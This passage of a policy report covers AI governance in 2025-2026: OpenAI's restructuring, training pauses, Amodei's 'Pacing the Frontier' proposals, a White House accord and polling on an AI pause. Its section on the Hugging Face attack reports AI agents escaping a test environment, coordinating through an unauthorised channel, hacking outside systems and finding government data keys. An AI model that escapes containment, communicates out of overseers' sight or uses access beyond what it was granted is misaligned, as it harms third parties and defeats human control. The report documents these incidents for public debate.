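This is strong evidence of outside influence, because OpenAI published its plan before the objections and changed it afterwards. The attorneys general probably mattered most, since they could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. The charities and former employees lacked that power, but they gave the attorneys general arguments and public support for using it.

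Investors still got the change worth most to them, ordinary shares with no cap on returns. They also had leverage, because the Japanese firm SoftBank had made part of a promised investment conditional on the restructuring. The Foundation's independence is doubtful too, because Altman and all but one of its other directors were also on the company's board when the deal was completed.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. A judge refused to block the restructuring before trial, and in May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue. The verdict left the new structure in place but did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

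### Pauses after the attack on Hugging Face

The new structure soon faced a difficult case when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack.

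*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, and within hours it paused training of its newest models. In one incident, agents found keys to data at the Department of Education, but they collected only public information. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to need more pauses.

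Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its leading model. Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the new model had done worse in safety tests.

OpenAI itself decided when to pause, and it will decide what counts as safe enough to resume. It isn't clear whether the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release, took part. Outsiders helped expose the problems. METR investigated the July attack, and another evaluator, Transluce, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a government site.

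*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, staff with relevant knowledge took part in the discussion but had little influence until an attack proved them right.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

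Some staff at frontier AI companies issued an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, called the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10%.

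On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that linked to the employees' letter and used its phrase. He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

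He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second would need government help because they are legally difficult. The difficulty is presumably that competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

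The employees may have influenced the essay, since Anthropic depends on researchers who are hard to replace. OpenAI's staff had shown in 2023 how much such pressure can achieve, and showed it again when Greg Brockman, the company's president, withheld a second donation to Leading the Future. But Amodei did not name the letter as a reason, and the attack on Hugging Face alone could have changed his mind.

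Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say" and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. None of his three steps provides for that deliberation. He called the second step "Democratic Coordination", but "democratic" refers to the countries where the companies are based, and company executives would still do much of the coordinating.

Altman agreed with the call to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk posted that "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk did not expect research itself to slow, and thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

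The two most powerful governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. A leading company has an interest in rules that keep its rivals behind. That is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but Amodei could still be right about the danger.

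### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document of voluntary commitments. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It asks companies that train or deploy frontier models to have:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
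- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and two executives of the data company Palantir. The guests it names were all from technology companies, and every signatory except Trump ran or helped run one.

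The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it created no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not name a common auditor or a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, which may have commercial reasons not to offend the company.

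The accord is fairly close to Amodei's first step, except that it does not require auditors to have the same access as employees. It contains nothing like his second step, a limit on the rate of progress, so a company could follow it completely and still develop models as fast as it liked. Trump opposed such a limit, and several of the companies had shown little interest in one.

Its supporters also disagreed about what should come next. Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu. The text allows for later laws. Congress, the elected body that could make the commitments binding, had no part in signing it.

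### Two plans for a limit

OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models despite their calls to slow down, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

A week later, Axios reported on debates inside both companies, based on interviews with more than two dozen people. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises the options as keeping future models inside the laboratory or stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had announced either policy for its next generation of models.

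Keeping a model private would slow AI less than one might expect, because the company could still use it to design its successor. Outsiders would also find it harder to see how capable the model was. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next leading model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage of training. Anthropic wanted better safeguards first, and he said no incident had caused the delay. The company was moving dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News.

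The delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because Anthropic accepted a disadvantage less than two weeks after listing its shares. But six weeks is a short time, and the managers who chose the delay can also end it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also asked for a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before training, submit to testing and admit evaluators. The law would also limit how far AI can improve itself without people, and stop companies without adequate safeguards from training or deploying models above capability levels set by a regulator.

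Under this proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The regulator could extend the wait, and some safety work would be exempt.

Altman and Brockman published their own plan a few hours later. They wanted developers to agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve.

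| | Amodei's plan | Altman and Brockman's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Congress and a regulator | Developers, by agreement |
| Who checks | Government agencies or licensed auditors | Not stated |
| What happens to a company that ignores it | The regulator can block training or release | Not stated |

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the main difference is who decides. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. Yet the plan he signed lets developers set the standards and gives governments no specific role.

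Even the choice of measure gives a company some power. OpenAI proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, or token:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Exame reports an $L$ of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as here, these correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones.

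OpenAI calculates these figures from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Pachocki also concedes that laboratories use different data, and that perplexity may not reflect improvements made after pre-training. If developers limited only perplexity, a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. OpenAI therefore wants to combine perplexity with other tests.

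Amodei's plan gives elected politicians more power, but critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks had made that charge in 2025. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part about whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real capture usually happens slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is public.

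Amodei has since said that federal rules should be a minimum and that complying with them should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who usually criticizes Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei's two positions make the charge of capture less convincing, because a company that wanted only to protect itself would probably not ask to remain liable.

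### Public support for a pause

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a six-month pause in 2023, published a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The signatories wanted to ban its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and there is "strong public buy-in". They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

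The statement would reverse the present arrangement, in which companies may proceed unless somebody stops them. But it included no method for measuring public support, and a vote in Congress, a referendum and a poll might give different results.

The polls in the table below asked Americans about the pace of AI. UA.News reports the CNBC poll, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports the Politico poll. Common Dreams also covers the poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm. The older results come from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) and Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The last column leaves out people who chose neither side.

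| Poll | The choice, in brief | More cautious | Less cautious | Neither | Cautious share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, 2026 | Pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, or continue | 52% | 32% | 16% | 62% |
| Politico, 2026 | Pause more advanced models, or continue | 48% | 31% | 21% | 61% |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 7% | 73% |
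| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right even if it is slower, or advance fast despite errors | 77% | 23% | 0% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow AI down, or speed it up | 72% | 8% | 20% | 90% |

The CNBC and Politico results differ by four points but nearly match when undecided respondents are excluded. The 2025 poll got a higher figure because it contrasted care with mistakes, which few people favour. The 2023 poll contrasted slowing down with speeding up, so people who supported the existing pace had no option that matched their view.

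The Data for Progress question combined two proposals, a ban and a pause, from a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Someone who liked the ban but not the pause could only support or oppose both. Data for Progress also surveyed likely voters, who may differ from the registered voters in CNBC's poll.

A poll measures which of the pollster's options people prefer when asked, but not how much they know, how strongly they care or what they would give up. A voter who supports a pause may not have considered that it could delay a medical treatment or last for years if Congress fails to agree.

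Opinion looks more mixed when people are asked about a trade-off. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A government can satisfy both wishes only if China is far enough behind or slows down too.

Still, none of these polls found more people who wanted faster development than slower, although the wording of the question changes how many people appear cautious. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

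A majority of voters (52%) wanted a general pause, but no frontier company has adopted one, so the companies' preference prevailed. Amodei, the executive who has argued most for slowing down, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI paused some of its training, but after security failures and without waiting for Congress.

At a forum before the midterm elections, Sanders said that the public had had "virtually no input" and that a handful of the richest people in the world had made virtually all the decisions about AI. The formal control structures of AI companies partly support his claim, especially those of Meta and xAI. His claim fits OpenAI's restructuring less well, because two elected attorneys general changed the outcome. Reports of these polls give results by party or age but not by income, so they can't show whether rich Americans in general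 want faster development than everyone else.

### Expertise, China and elections

One argument for letting the companies set the pace is that they know most about their models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the 72% who wanted to slow down in 2023 chose a bad time. But they may have wanted time to prepare laws or protect jobs, which weak models would not have prevented.

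Expertise also helps people estimate a risk, but it doesn't settle who should accept it. An engineer may know better than a truck driver whether a model can evade its safeguards, but both would suffer if it did. The companies' experts also disagree with each other, and OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored some of theirs. The case for relying on experts is therefore stronger when deciding how to test a model than when deciding how much danger the public should tolerate.

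Competition with China is the main argument against a pause. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, China might develop the most powerful systems first, and Americans would have even less say over them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would respond with tighter controls on chips and better protection against model theft. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

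The size of that lead determines how much slowing it permits, but the size is uncertain and may shrink. The lead is a better argument for a short delay than for an indefinite pause. An agreement with Beijing would help, but the two governments have so far committed only to talks and a channel for reporting incidents. OpenAI makes a similar point about its American rivals, since a laboratory that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same. This uncertainty supports common rules with independent checks, which neither the accord nor OpenAI's plan provides.

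Elected governments have a mandate that companies and pollsters lack. Trump won the 2024 election after his party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Congress, which has not passed a pause, is also elected. On this view, voters who want a slower pace should elect politicians who will impose one.

But an election combines many questions in one choice. Someone who voted for Trump because of prices did not necessarily support his AI policy. In the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so voters who care about it may not know whom to choose. People outside the United States have no vote on it.

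Elected bodies can also be slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. They can act faster when the harm is obvious, as the EU did after people used Grok to make sexualised images. But a law on the pace of frontier AI would have to come before the harm it is meant to prevent, and in the United States it would have to get past a president who has promised not to slow AI down.
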